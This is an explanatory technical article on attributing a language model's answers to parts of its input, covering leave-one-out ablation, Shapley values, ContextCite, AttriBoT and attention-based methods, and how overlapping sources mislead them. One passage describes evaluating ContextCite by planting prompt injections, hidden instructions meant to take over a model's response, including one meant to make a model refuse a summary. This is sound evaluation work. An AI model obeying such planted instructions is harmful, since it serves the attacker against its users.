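# Explaining a language model's answer by removing its sources one at a time, and when the result can be trusted

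## What removing a source can and cannot show

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led it to a particular answer. That input usually includes more than the question. A search assistant gives the model retrieved web pages, an agent adds its own notes and tool results, and in a team of agents each model reads what the others have written. When an answer is wrong, or when someone deserves credit for it, people want to know where it came from. A common test is to remove one piece of the input, run the model again, and see whether the answer changes, then put the piece back and repeat with the next one.

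Suppose three agents send a model messages about a delivery. Agent A writes that the parcel will come on Thursday, Agent B that the warehouse has confirmed Thursday, and Agent C that the van has a new driver. A user asks which day the parcel will come, and the model answers "Thursday". Which message did the answer come from?

The model that answers is the *listener*, and the three agents are *speakers*. A *source* is one removable piece of the listener's input, which here is a message but elsewhere could be a passage, a memory or a tool result. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly treats single sentences as sources, but its definition allows anything from a word to a whole document. An *episode* is one question with one fixed set of sources, however many times the listener runs on it. *Ablation* means removing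 a source by deleting, masking or replacing it. *Overlap* is how much of the information in one source is also available from the other sources or from what the listener already knows. In this episode, A and B overlap almost completely, and C overlaps with neither.

### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect of a source is the change in the listener's answer, or in the probability of that answer, when this source goes and all the others stay. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the probability version as

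effect of source i = log p(answer | question, all sources) − log p(answer | question, all sources except i)

where "answer" is the exact text that the listener originally produced. If the probability of "Thursday" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without a message, the effect of that message is log 3, about 1.1 in natural logarithms. The listener generates nothing new here. As *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes for its own scores, the experimenter forces the tokens (word pieces) of the original response back through the model and reads off their probabilities. With n sources this takes n + 1 passes, and cheaper approximations exist.

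The other version has the model generate a new answer without the source and compares it with the original. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses both versions, measuring the drop in log-probability and how much a regenerated response differs in meaning from the original.

The fixed-answer version doesn't show what the listener would have answered instead. If the probability of "Thursday" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the effect is 0.50, but a listener that always picks its most probable answer still picks "Thursday". With only two possible answers, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 gives an effect of 0.04 but changes the answer. Removing B's message might also just make "on Thursday" the more probable wording, which would lower the probability of the original string even though the day hadn't changed. The experimenter also needs the model's token probabilities, which an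 outsider may not have.

Fresh answers avoid these problems but vary by chance. Suppose the listener, on unchanged input, answers "Thursday" 70% of the time and "Friday" 30%. Two runs on identical input then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so removing a message with no influence will seem to change the answer in 42% of comparisons. This figure is the *noise floor*, and removal results mean little without it. It can be far lower in practice. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice and found that its correctness changed on 3% of the control questions. Comparing whole distributions of answers over many runs is more thorough, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this for the sentences in a model's written reasoning.

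Someone must also decide whether two answers count as the same, or how good each one is, and a model used as the judge adds its own noise. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) had a judge score fixed answers three times at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from generation. The three scores still split two to one on 5.34% of the scoring items when all the agents' contributions were present, and on 22.33% of items for at least one subset of the agents.

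### Needed, sufficient and used

If we ignore chance, removing any one message in the delivery example leaves the listener's answer unchanged. Without A's message, the listener still has B's and answers "Thursday", and the reverse is true without B's. Removing C's message, which is about the driver, has no effect either. All three agents therefore score zero, although only A and B supplied the day.

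The zeros correctly show that no single message was *needed* given everything else in the input. They don't show whether a message was *sufficient*, meaning that it would have produced the answer alone when an empty input would not. A source can be sufficient without being needed. The zeros also don't show whether the listener *used* the message in this particular run. Yuan and colleagues make a similar distinction for documents, between needing one region of a page, depending on the fact that the region states, and having read that region rather than a copy.

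They also measured how often the difference matters. When the input held a second copy of the fact, between 41% and 56% of four models' correct answers stayed correct when the benchmark's annotated location was masked, but not when every annotated copy was masked. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and the experimenters chose inputs that contained copies. The range therefore shows how badly removing a single source can mislead when sources overlap, but not how often it misleads in general.

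Whether a message *supports* the answer is another separate question, and a reader can often settle it without running the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If the listener misreads A's message and answers "Tuesday", the message caused the answer but doesn't support it.

An example with two sources is enough to show the limits of removing one source at a time. Let v be 1 when the listener gives the answer in question and 0 otherwise.

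| Case | v with no source | v with A only | v with B only | v with both | Leave-one-out effects (A, B) | Shapley values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Listener already knows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When only A matters, the test correctly credits A alone. When either message suffices, both effects are zero, even though the two messages together raised v from 0 to 1. Both messages are needed if A writes that the parcel comes the day after the inspection and B writes that the inspection is on Wednesday. Removing either one then destroys the answer, so both effects are 1 and they add up to 2, twice the total to be explained. Leave-one-out effects therefore can't be reliably read as shares of the credit.

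Removing one message at a time also shows zero effect for each of two messages both when either message is enough and when the listener already knew the day. Another run with both messages removed distinguishes these cases. With three or more speakers, single removals leave more unknown, because removing one message leaves several others in place and never shows what a single message does alone. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) points out that finding pieces of information that matter only jointly requires runs on combinations.

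A result of zero needs careful interpretation even when the listener can answer correctly without A's message, because a false message in its place may still make the listener do badly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model works out a logical expression step by step. A strong model reaches the right result when it resamples from any step, so no single step changes its chance of being right. A substantively different step in the same place might still have led it to a wrong answer.

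None of the runs in the table shows which messages the model used. Suppose either message is enough to answer the question, and one listener stops at the first message that names a day while another checks both messages against each other. The two listeners give identical answers in all four conditions. Yuan and colleagues likewise conclude that when two regions state the same fact, masking either or both cannot reveal which of them the model read.

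Real inputs probably include every case in the table. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a question about the weather in Antarctica came with 98 sentences of context. Two of them accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Single removals describe an input like that well. But *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) warns that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap, and *MaxShapley* (2025) notes that retrieved sources both overlap and complement one another. Steps in written reasoning also overlap. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that intervened on one step at a time and found no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to the other steps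 containing enough information to recover the answer.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, gives the sources values that always add up to the total change in v, which removing them one at a time does not guarantee. To calculate it, we add the sources one at a time, record how much v rises with each, and average over all possible orders. Suppose there are two sources. If either is enough to produce the answer, the first one added raises v by 1 and the second by 0. If both are needed, the first raises v by 0 and the second by 1. Each source comes first in one order and second in the other, so its value is ½ in both cases.

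For n sources the formula, as Jiang and colleagues give it, is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of sources that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two sources both weights are ½, and the value of A becomes

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

The first bracket is what A achieves alone, and the second is its leave-one-out effect. With two sources, the Shapley value is therefore the plain average of a test of sufficiency and a test of need. Interchangeable messages score only on the first bracket, and messages that depend on each other score only on the second, so the average does not distinguish the two cases.

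For the original delivery, the Shapley value gives A and B ½ each and C zero, which is closer to what most people would want than the three zeros from leave-one-out. Jiang and colleagues give a starker example, in which three agents submit the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent has a leave-one-out effect of zero but a Shapley value of 14/3.

However, a positive Shapley value does not mean that a source is indispensable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes this point about collections of models: a model whose behaviour its peers can reproduce exactly may still receive a positive value, because the method is designed to share rewards fairly, not to identify which models can be removed without loss. A positive value also does not show that the listener used the source. B's half comes from orders in which B arrives before A, but in the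 actual episode the listener had both messages. An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs v for every subset of the sources, or 1,024 subsets for ten speakers.

### Episodes, seeds, models and overlap

All of this concerns one episode. To draw conclusions about removal tests in general, a study has to repeat the test across different episodes, random seeds, models, and degrees of overlap between sources. Adding more of one does not make up for having too few of another.

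Running each episode more times does not make up for having too few episodes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the different answers a model generates to the same question. Averaging over more answers shrinks only the second part. Suppose a source is needed in half of all possible episodes and the listener is deterministic. The count in a sample of 100 episodes will still vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, even if each episode is run a thousand times. Repeated runs are still needed, however. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes letting one generation represent everything a model might produce from a prompt as a sampling fallacy, because chance variation is then mistaken for an effect of the prompt.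 Similarly, if a source is removed and only one new answer is generated, a change in the answer may be due to chance rather than the removal.

Now add models. If a study runs M models on the same E episodes, K times each, and treats models and episodes as random samples, the error variance of its average removal effect is

σ²(model)/M + σ²(episode)/E + σ²(model × episode)/(M·E) + σ²(run)/(M·E·K)

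If M stays at 1, the first term stays the same however large E gets, because more episodes with one model do not add models to the sample. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists the corresponding mistake in psychological research on language models, where treating many outputs of one model as independent participants inflates the effective sample size.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, quantifies this with simulated data in which models grade short texts by language learners. A coefficient between 0 and 1 measures how well scores carry over to other acceptable prompts and models. It was 0.74 with one prompt, one model and one run. Five runs raised it to 0.78, and three models with one run each raised it to 0.87. The sizes of these gains depend on variances that Kishore chose, so they are no guide to removal tests, but adding models will help more than adding runs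 wherever models differ from one another more than runs do. Kishore also shows that the coefficient depends on whether the claim is about capable models in general or only the models tested. With four prompts and three models, it was 0.93 for the general claim and 0.98 for the claim about those three. A study of one model can therefore still be sound if its claims are limited to that model.

The word "seed" has two meanings here. A *sampling seed* fixes the random choices a finished model makes while generating text, so changing it gives another answer from the same model. A *training seed* fixes the random choices made during training, which *PolyPythias* (2025) specifies as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so changing it gives another model. Fifty sampling seeds therefore provide information about the run term of the formula but not the model term.

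Even models that differ only in their training seed can behave differently. *PolyPythias* added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of small research models and found mostly consistent behaviour, with some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token. These probabilities diverged during training, and in the smaller models they never converged again. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds. Pairs of the resulting models agreed on about 95% of individual predictions in one reading task, but on only 68% in a test of causal reasoning. Such disagreement bears directly on leave-one-out effects, which are measured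 on individual answers.

Whether a finding about one model holds for another can also depend on the level at which it is described. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the preceding token, across nine seeds at each of four model sizes. The heads emerged at similar points in training, but their position in the network varied more. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) likewise found that the smallest Pythia models followed similar paths in learning to resolve ambiguous words whatever the seed, but the layer containing the important heads varied. Two models trained from different seeds might therefore depend on the same message but process it differently.

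Unlike the other three, overlap changes the effect itself rather than adding noise around a true value. In the table, A's effect is 1 when only A supplies the day and 0 when B supplies it too, although A's message is the same in both cases. If a study's sources never repeat one another, adding episodes, seeds or models will not show what happens when they do. Including both conditions helps only if the study reports them separately. If half the episodes are of each kind, A's average effect is 0.5, but its effect is never 0.5 in any single episode.

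## Attributing an answer to passages in its context

Leave-one-out tests need one extra pass through the model for each source, which takes a lot of compute when the sources are the sentences of a long document. In TyDi QA, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, a question comes with 166 sentences of context on average and sometimes with more than 800. Two methods from 2024 reduce the compute needed. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes about half of the sources at a time and infers from many such removals what each source contributes. AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, approximates the effect of removing each source on its own.

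### How ContextCite works

ContextCite starts from an answer that a language model has already written. It splits the context into sources, normally sentences. It then independently deletes each source with a 50% chance and measures the probability that the model assigns to the original answer given only the remaining sources. It repeats the deletion and measurement 32 times, recording which sources were present and the probability each time.

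The program fits a linear model to these records:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, d is the number of sources, and vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not. The left side is the logit of p, which is easier to predict with a sum than p itself because it can take any value, while p must stay between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i and estimates how much the logit rises when that source is present.

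Normally 32 records would not be enough to determine the weights of 98 sentences, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This only makes sense if few sources matter. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, and counted how many removals changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. The count was often small, even in long contexts. When few sources matter, the number of rounds needed grows roughly as k log d, where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total number of sources. The number of rounds therefore depends much more on how many sentences the answer draws on than on the length of the document.

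The same rounds of removal work for every sentence of the answer, because the program can compute each sentence's probability separately. It keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed when it does this, which can hide a source. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The program may find no source for the second sentence, because the first still supplies the year.

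### Measuring the quality of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The *top-k drop* removes the k sources with the highest scores, all together, and records how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

top-k drop = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except the k highest-scoring)

A larger drop means the method has found more influential sources. The *linear prediction score*, which the literature calls the linear datamodeling score, covers all the sources rather than the top few. Computing it involves drawing new random subsets of the sources and adding up the method's scores for the sources in each. These sums are the predictions, and the linear prediction score is their rank correlation with the probabilities that the listener gives to the answer when shown each subset. It equals 1 if the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the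 probabilities.

The tests used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). With 32 rounds of removing sources, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and 64, 128 or 256 rounds could improve it further. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out directly finds the source whose removal has the largest effect, but this doesn't guarantee the best result when several sources are removed at once.

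One of the rival methods, averaging attention weights, came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so a researcher who tested only Llama would have recommended a method that fails on the other model. The linear prediction score was also lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated single words rather than sentences as sources, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

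ContextCite's results also vary because it picks subsets of the sources at random. A new draw gives somewhat different weights even when the model, question and answer stay the same. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on long documents, the rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 rounds, and they reported only averages. It is therefore worth repeating the run with a new draw before relying on the ranking for a single answer.

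### How AttriBoT saves computation

AttriBoT combines several ways of making the passes of a leave-one-out test cheaper or fewer.

One way to speed up the test leaves its result unchanged, apart from rounding errors. The usual type of language model stores intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the program removes source 20, it can therefore reuse what it stored for sources 1 to 19. This halves the computation in theory, and it made the test about 1.6 times faster in practice.

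AttriBoT can also begin with paragraphs. It removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the few whose removal lowers the probability of the answer most, joins them into a shorter context, and tests single sentences only there. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time. Liu and colleagues compared the two on HotpotQA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found a correlation of 0.97, so one sentence could seldom substitute for another in the same paragraph in that dataset. The correlation doesn't measure repetition across paragraphs, which is a more serious problem for this shortcut. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one alone barely changes the answer's probability, and the program may discard both before testing their sentences.

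The largest reduction in computation comes from using a smaller *proxy model*, which takes the large model's answer and computes the leave-one-out effects in its place. Across the sentences of HotpotQA, the effects from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion one, and a 1-billion model still reached 0.88. A more careful variant uses the proxy only to prune the context, then tests the remaining sentences with the large model. Liu and colleagues used a statistical outlier test to identify the sentences with exceptionally large effects on the large model. The 8-billion proxy's top ten sentences, out of about 41 on average, included 85% of them. The variant misses the other 15% because the large model never tests sentences that the proxy has removed.

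Together the shortcuts made the test more than 300 times faster, and explaining an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. How much computation exact results require remains a research question. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to a model are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out effects at once with a mathematical guarantee, assuming stability.

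### What agreement between a model and its proxy means

The correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 show that the proxy and the large model both give less probability to an answer the large model wrote when the same sentences are missing. The proxy might not have given that answer itself, or might have drawn it from different sources, so the correlations aren't enough to conclude that models of one family use their sources in the same way.

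Much of the agreement may also come from the documents. A HotpotQA question comes with about ten paragraphs, most of them irrelevant, and any competent reader would depend on the few that contain the facts. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT's approximations agreed better with the passages human annotators marked as important than with the large model's exact effects.

Liu and colleagues tried proxies from other model families. They used Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as proxies for the large Llama, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The shortcuts still worked, though somewhat less well. This is useful evidence that the method isn't tied to one family, but it comes from a handful of pairs, all tested on answering questions from supplied documents. We can't infer from it how well a proxy works when the larger model could have answered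 from memory.

A small proxy may give a passage a high score because it needs the passage to answer, even when its larger relative would give the same answer without it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) gives reason to expect this. It replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one, asked the question again, and counted how often the model still repeated the original value. Among Qwen2.5 models, this share rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%, about twice the rate of the Qwen model of similar size.

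### Two passages that state the same fact

The two methods also estimate different quantities. Liu and colleagues judged ContextCite by how well it recovered the sources with the largest leave-one-out effects, and AttriBoT did equally well with far less computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged leave-one-out partly by how well it predicted the results of removing random halves of the context, and ContextCite did better. Both results can be right, because leave-one-out measures a source's effect when everything else is present, while ContextCite estimates its average effect over random subsets. These two measures are equal if the effects of separate sources add up, but not if two passages state the same fact.

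Suppose passages A and B both say the parcel will come on Thursday, and the listener gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.95 with either or both of them and 0.05 with neither. The corresponding logits are 2.94 and −2.94. Adding A raises the logit by 5.89 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present. A linear fit to all four combinations, without a penalty, gives each passage a weight of 2.94, the average of those two increases.

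| Passages present | Actual probability of "Thursday" | Probability from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Leave-one-out would score both passages at zero, so the linear fit is much better at finding them. But the fit also predicts that removing one passage lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.81, when nothing changes. The linear prediction score is still high, at 0.82 over these four combinations, because it measures only order and the fit correctly ranks "neither" last.

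More copies make the problem worse. A copy affects the answer only in rounds where the coin tosses have removed all the others, so each of three copies gets a quarter of the total change, and each of five gets a sixteenth. The Shapley value would give each of the five a fifth. The LASSO penalty shrinks small weights further and can reduce them to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and advised users to hold out a few rounds and check the model's predictions against them. Given the table, that check should compare the predicted values as well as their order.

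Kernel SHAP weights the subsets differently so that the same kind of regression estimates Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it and found that the sources chosen by the plain version had a larger top-k drop, especially with few rounds. This is a reason to prefer the plain version for finding influential sources, but not for dividing credit among copies.

Yuan and colleagues saw this splitting of credit in real documents. They ran ContextCite with 128 rounds on pages from long reports and compared facts that appeared in several places with facts that appeared only once. When a fact was repeated, the passage that the benchmark's annotators had marked got about a third of the usual score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together got about as much as a single passage normally would, but a reader shown only the top few sources could easily miss the marked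 passage. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests for the same weakness by adding full or partial copies of retrieved passages and measuring whether a method splits credit among them.

### Predicting removal effects from attention

Later methods need less computation than ContextCite and AttriBoT. They estimate the effect of removing a source from the model's attention weights, which are already computed when the model generates the answer. A language model contains hundreds of *attention heads*, and for each new token every head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. In the ContextCite tests, simply averaging these weights across heads worked for one model and failed for another.

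*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns how much to rely on each attention head. AT2 scores a source by multiplying the attention it receives from each head by that head's learned coefficient, then adding the results. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random subsets of tokens from 2,000 training examples, 32 times per example, and adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores track the measured changes in probability. Training takes about 64,000 passes for each model. After that, explaining a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass.

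On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as a ContextCite-style fit with many removals per answer, even though plain averaging again did badly on Phi. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself, so they seem to depend more on the model than on the dataset.

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to images, audio and video, without the training. It adds up the attention that each source receives in the last third of the model's layers. A source may be a passage, an image or one second of a recording. To test the method, Yan and colleagues blanked out the top-ranked sources and measured how much more the log-probability of the answer fell than when they blanked out the same number at random. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniTrace achieved 77% to 96% of the extra fall that leave-one-out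 did, depending on the type of input, without the 16 to 41 extra passes per question that leave-one-out needed.

However, Yan and colleagues had chosen the settings using that model. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model from another family, the same settings reached only 23% of leave-one-out's result for documents with text and images. Training the head weights on removals, as AT2 does, raised this to 96%. Most of the trained weight lay outside the last third of the layers, so the useful attention was in other heads. A rule that uses the right heads in one model may not use the right ones in another, and checking it requires the removals it was meant to replace.

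For video on the same model, the trained version had 1.8 times the effect of leave-one-out. Leave-one-out probably ranks neighbouring seconds of video too low, because they look much alike and removing any one of them changes little. The test hides a fifth of the clip at once, so it can remove similar seconds together.

### Checking removal against other evidence

All these tests check quality by removing sources again. In the AT2 paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that they use ablations as ground truth for both training and evaluating the method. The tests are still informative because the subsets are new and the predictions could fail. A high score means that one can predict how removing particular sources will change the answer's probability, which is what someone needs to know before shortening a context.

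A high top-k drop and a high linear prediction score don't show that the method has identified the sources the listener used. If two listeners read their messages differently but give the same probabilities under every removal, any set of attribution scores will have the same top-k drop and linear prediction score for both, however many rounds or episodes are run.

Human judgement is one alternative standard, and it ranks the methods differently. Yan and colleagues used documents divided into 15 quotes, some of which annotators had marked as evidence:

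| Method | Extra fall in log-probability per token from hiding its top two quotes | Chance that it ranks a marked quote above an unmarked one |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.389 | 0.743 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.368 | 0.721 |
| OmniTrace | 0.351 | 0.829 |
| Similarity to the answer | 0.216 | 0.763 |

The two removal-based methods do best in the first column of figures and worst in the second. The second column relies on annotators, who mark what supports an answer, but the model may have depended on something else, so these figures don't show which sources the model used either.

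A better test is to plant the cause of an answer and check whether the method finds it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to take over the model's response. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of cases. Some of the test sets had only about twenty examples, but the result is strong evidence that the method works when one source has a large effect and no other source repeats it. In one apparent failure, an attack was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, but ContextCite instead attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the attack, so the planted text was probably not the cause.

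Abbas and colleagues' false values provide a harder test. If the model adopted the false value, they labelled the claim as coming from the context, and if it repeated the original, as coming from memory. They then measured how often a method's scores put a context claim and a memory claim in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. ContextCite, run with 64 rounds on Qwen2.5-7B only, scored 0.507, with a 95% interval from 0.413 to 0.605. The interval is wide because only 35 of the 426 labelled claims on that model came from memory.

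Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage tests something different from inserting a false value into it. Deletion takes away support for every possible value at once, whereas a false value forces the model to answer from either the passage or its memory. Deletion also has little effect when the passage overlaps with other passages or with the model's memory.

This is a serious result for anyone who wants to use removal scores to tell context from memory, but the experiment doesn't test whether a method can pick the right passage from several. The false value also makes the passages contradict the model's memory. The original passages may have agreed with it, and the model could have used both. The label also depends on the size of the change. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims counted as coming from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200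 years off.

The best signals in the comparison contrasted the model's predictions with and without the context at the exact token where the disputed value appears, and averaged 0.79 across the six models. But when Abbas and colleagues looked only at claims that Qwen2.5-7B could already produce without any passages, the score of their own version fell from 0.776 to 0.651. They concluded that it mostly detects what the model had already learned, and that distinguishing this from what the model used is still an open problem.

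## Sources that repeat one another

If two messages both say that the parcel will come on Thursday, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged. How often this happens in a removal test depends on how much the messages overlap, which the experimenter usually chooses. A small model with four speakers shows how much that choice alone can change the result.

### The same listener at different levels of overlap

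Suppose one speaker, the holder, always has the fact the listener needs. Each of the other three speakers independently has it with probability r. Speakers who have the fact include it in their messages, and the listener answers correctly if at least one message contains it.

Removing the holder's message changes the answer only when none of the other three has the fact. Each of them lacks it with probability 1 − r, so the holder's average leave-one-out effect is

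(1 − r)³

The other three speakers always have an effect of zero, because the holder's message is still there when one of theirs is removed. The holder's Shapley value also falls as r rises, but more slowly. If k of the other speakers have the fact, then k + 1 messages are interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 1/(k + 1). Averaging over k gives the holder an average Shapley value of [1 − (1 − r)⁴] / (4r).

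| r | Holder's average leave-one-out effect | Holder's average Shapley value | Success with the holder's message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.860 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.278 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 1 |

The listener reads its messages in the same way in every row.

A researcher who runs 100 episodes at r = 0.1 will find that removing the holder's message changes about 73 answers, and may report that removal usually finds the speaker who supplied the fact. At r = 0.5, only 12 or 13 answers will change. At r = 0.9, there is a 90% chance that no answers will change, and the researcher may conclude that the method doesn't work or that the listener ignores the holder. Running more episodes at one value of r would only make the estimate for that value more precise.

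In each of these episodes, the test still correctly shows whether the listener needed the holder's message. A researcher who also records how many other speakers had the fact can report the effect separately for each number. The effect is 1 when no other speaker had the fact and 0 otherwise, whatever r is.

Knowing r isn't enough to predict the result, which also depends on how many speakers there are and whether they tend to know the same facts. With ten speakers instead of four, the effect at r = 0.1 drops from 0.729 to 0.387. Speakers who have read the same web page will tend to know a fact or miss it together. If the other three always all know the fact or all lack it, the holder's average effect is 1 − r, so at r = 0.5 it is 0.5 rather than 0.125.

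Overlap varies widely between real documents too. Yuan and colleagues had a Claude model search long PDF files for other places that state the fact a question asks about. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions had a copy outside the passage the benchmark marks as correct. Two human reviewers checked a sample and found copies for 2 of 15 questions the model had marked as having none, so the true share is probably higher. Across all the questions examined in this benchmark, the share was 54% for financial reports, which repeat key figures in several statements, and 4% for tutorial slides.

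These copies made a large difference when Yuan and colleagues masked the marked passage. Four models kept between 76% and 94% of their correct answers when the fact also appeared elsewhere in the input, but only between 11% and 33% when it appeared once. The two groups contain different questions, so difficulty may explain some of the gap, but studying one group alone would give a very different impression of the method than studying the other. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) isolates the effect of repetition better, though for the different task of tracing answers to training documents. It trains models on invented facts, changes one property of the documents at a time, and finds that more redundancy consistently makes attribution worse.

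### Sharing credit among duplicates

Jiang and colleagues tested the case r = 1 with cloned agents. Their team of three agents answered medical questions, and a judge awarded points for each criterion the result met. Without clones, the leave-one-out ranking of the agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.575 with the ranking from exact Shapley values, where 1 means the same order. When every agent had an identical clone, the correlation was 0.

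Clones make this outcome certain. After any single source is removed, its clone still supplies the same content, so every effect is zero and there is no ranking to compare. Strictly, the correlation is then undefined, so the 0 must be a convention. The three agents with identical 14-point answers also all score zero, because removing one leaves two that supply the same answer.

The competing methods' results are identical to the last digit with and without clones. Jiang and colleagues seem to have assumed that cloning would not affect those methods instead of rerunning them. The test therefore confirms what leave-one-out must do with exact clones, but it is not evidence that the other methods handle them well.

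Whether two contributions count as duplicates can also be a matter of judgement. In Jiang and colleagues' method, a language model reads the record of a single run and works out which agents could have supported each part of the result. The method then uses these judgements to compute Shapley values. In one case, two agents both linked a set of arm ulcers to cutaneous leishmaniasis, a skin infection. The first wrote that the ulcers should raise strong suspicion of the disease, and the second gave it as the diagnosis. The criterion required a statement that the ulcers "may indicate" the disease, and the method accepted only the more cautious wording. It gave the first agent all 7 points, although each agent's actual Shapley value was 3.5.

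Duplicates can also do harm. An agent that keeps notes over a long conversation may retrieve two memories that repeat the same mistake, and removing one leaves the other in place. Suppose a group of m memories lowers the agent's performance by Δ whenever at least one of them is present, and further copies do no extra damage. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *MeClear* that if m is 2 or more, each memory in the group has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of −Δ/m. The leave-one-out effect is 0 because the remaining copies still cause the full penalty. The Shapley value is a memory's average effect when memories are added in random order. The first member of the group to be added causes the whole penalty, and each member has a 1 in m chance of being first.

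The proof assumes that the false memories do the same damage whatever else the agent has retrieved. This is often untrue, because without the correct memory the agent would fail anyway. Suppose the agent succeeds only when it has the correct memory and neither of two false ones. A false memory then lowers performance only if it is added after the correct one and before the other false one, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/6, where the theorem would give −1/2. The leave-one-out effects are still zero, so leave-one-out still misses the false memories, and the Shapley value is harder to detect in a small sample because it is closer to zero.

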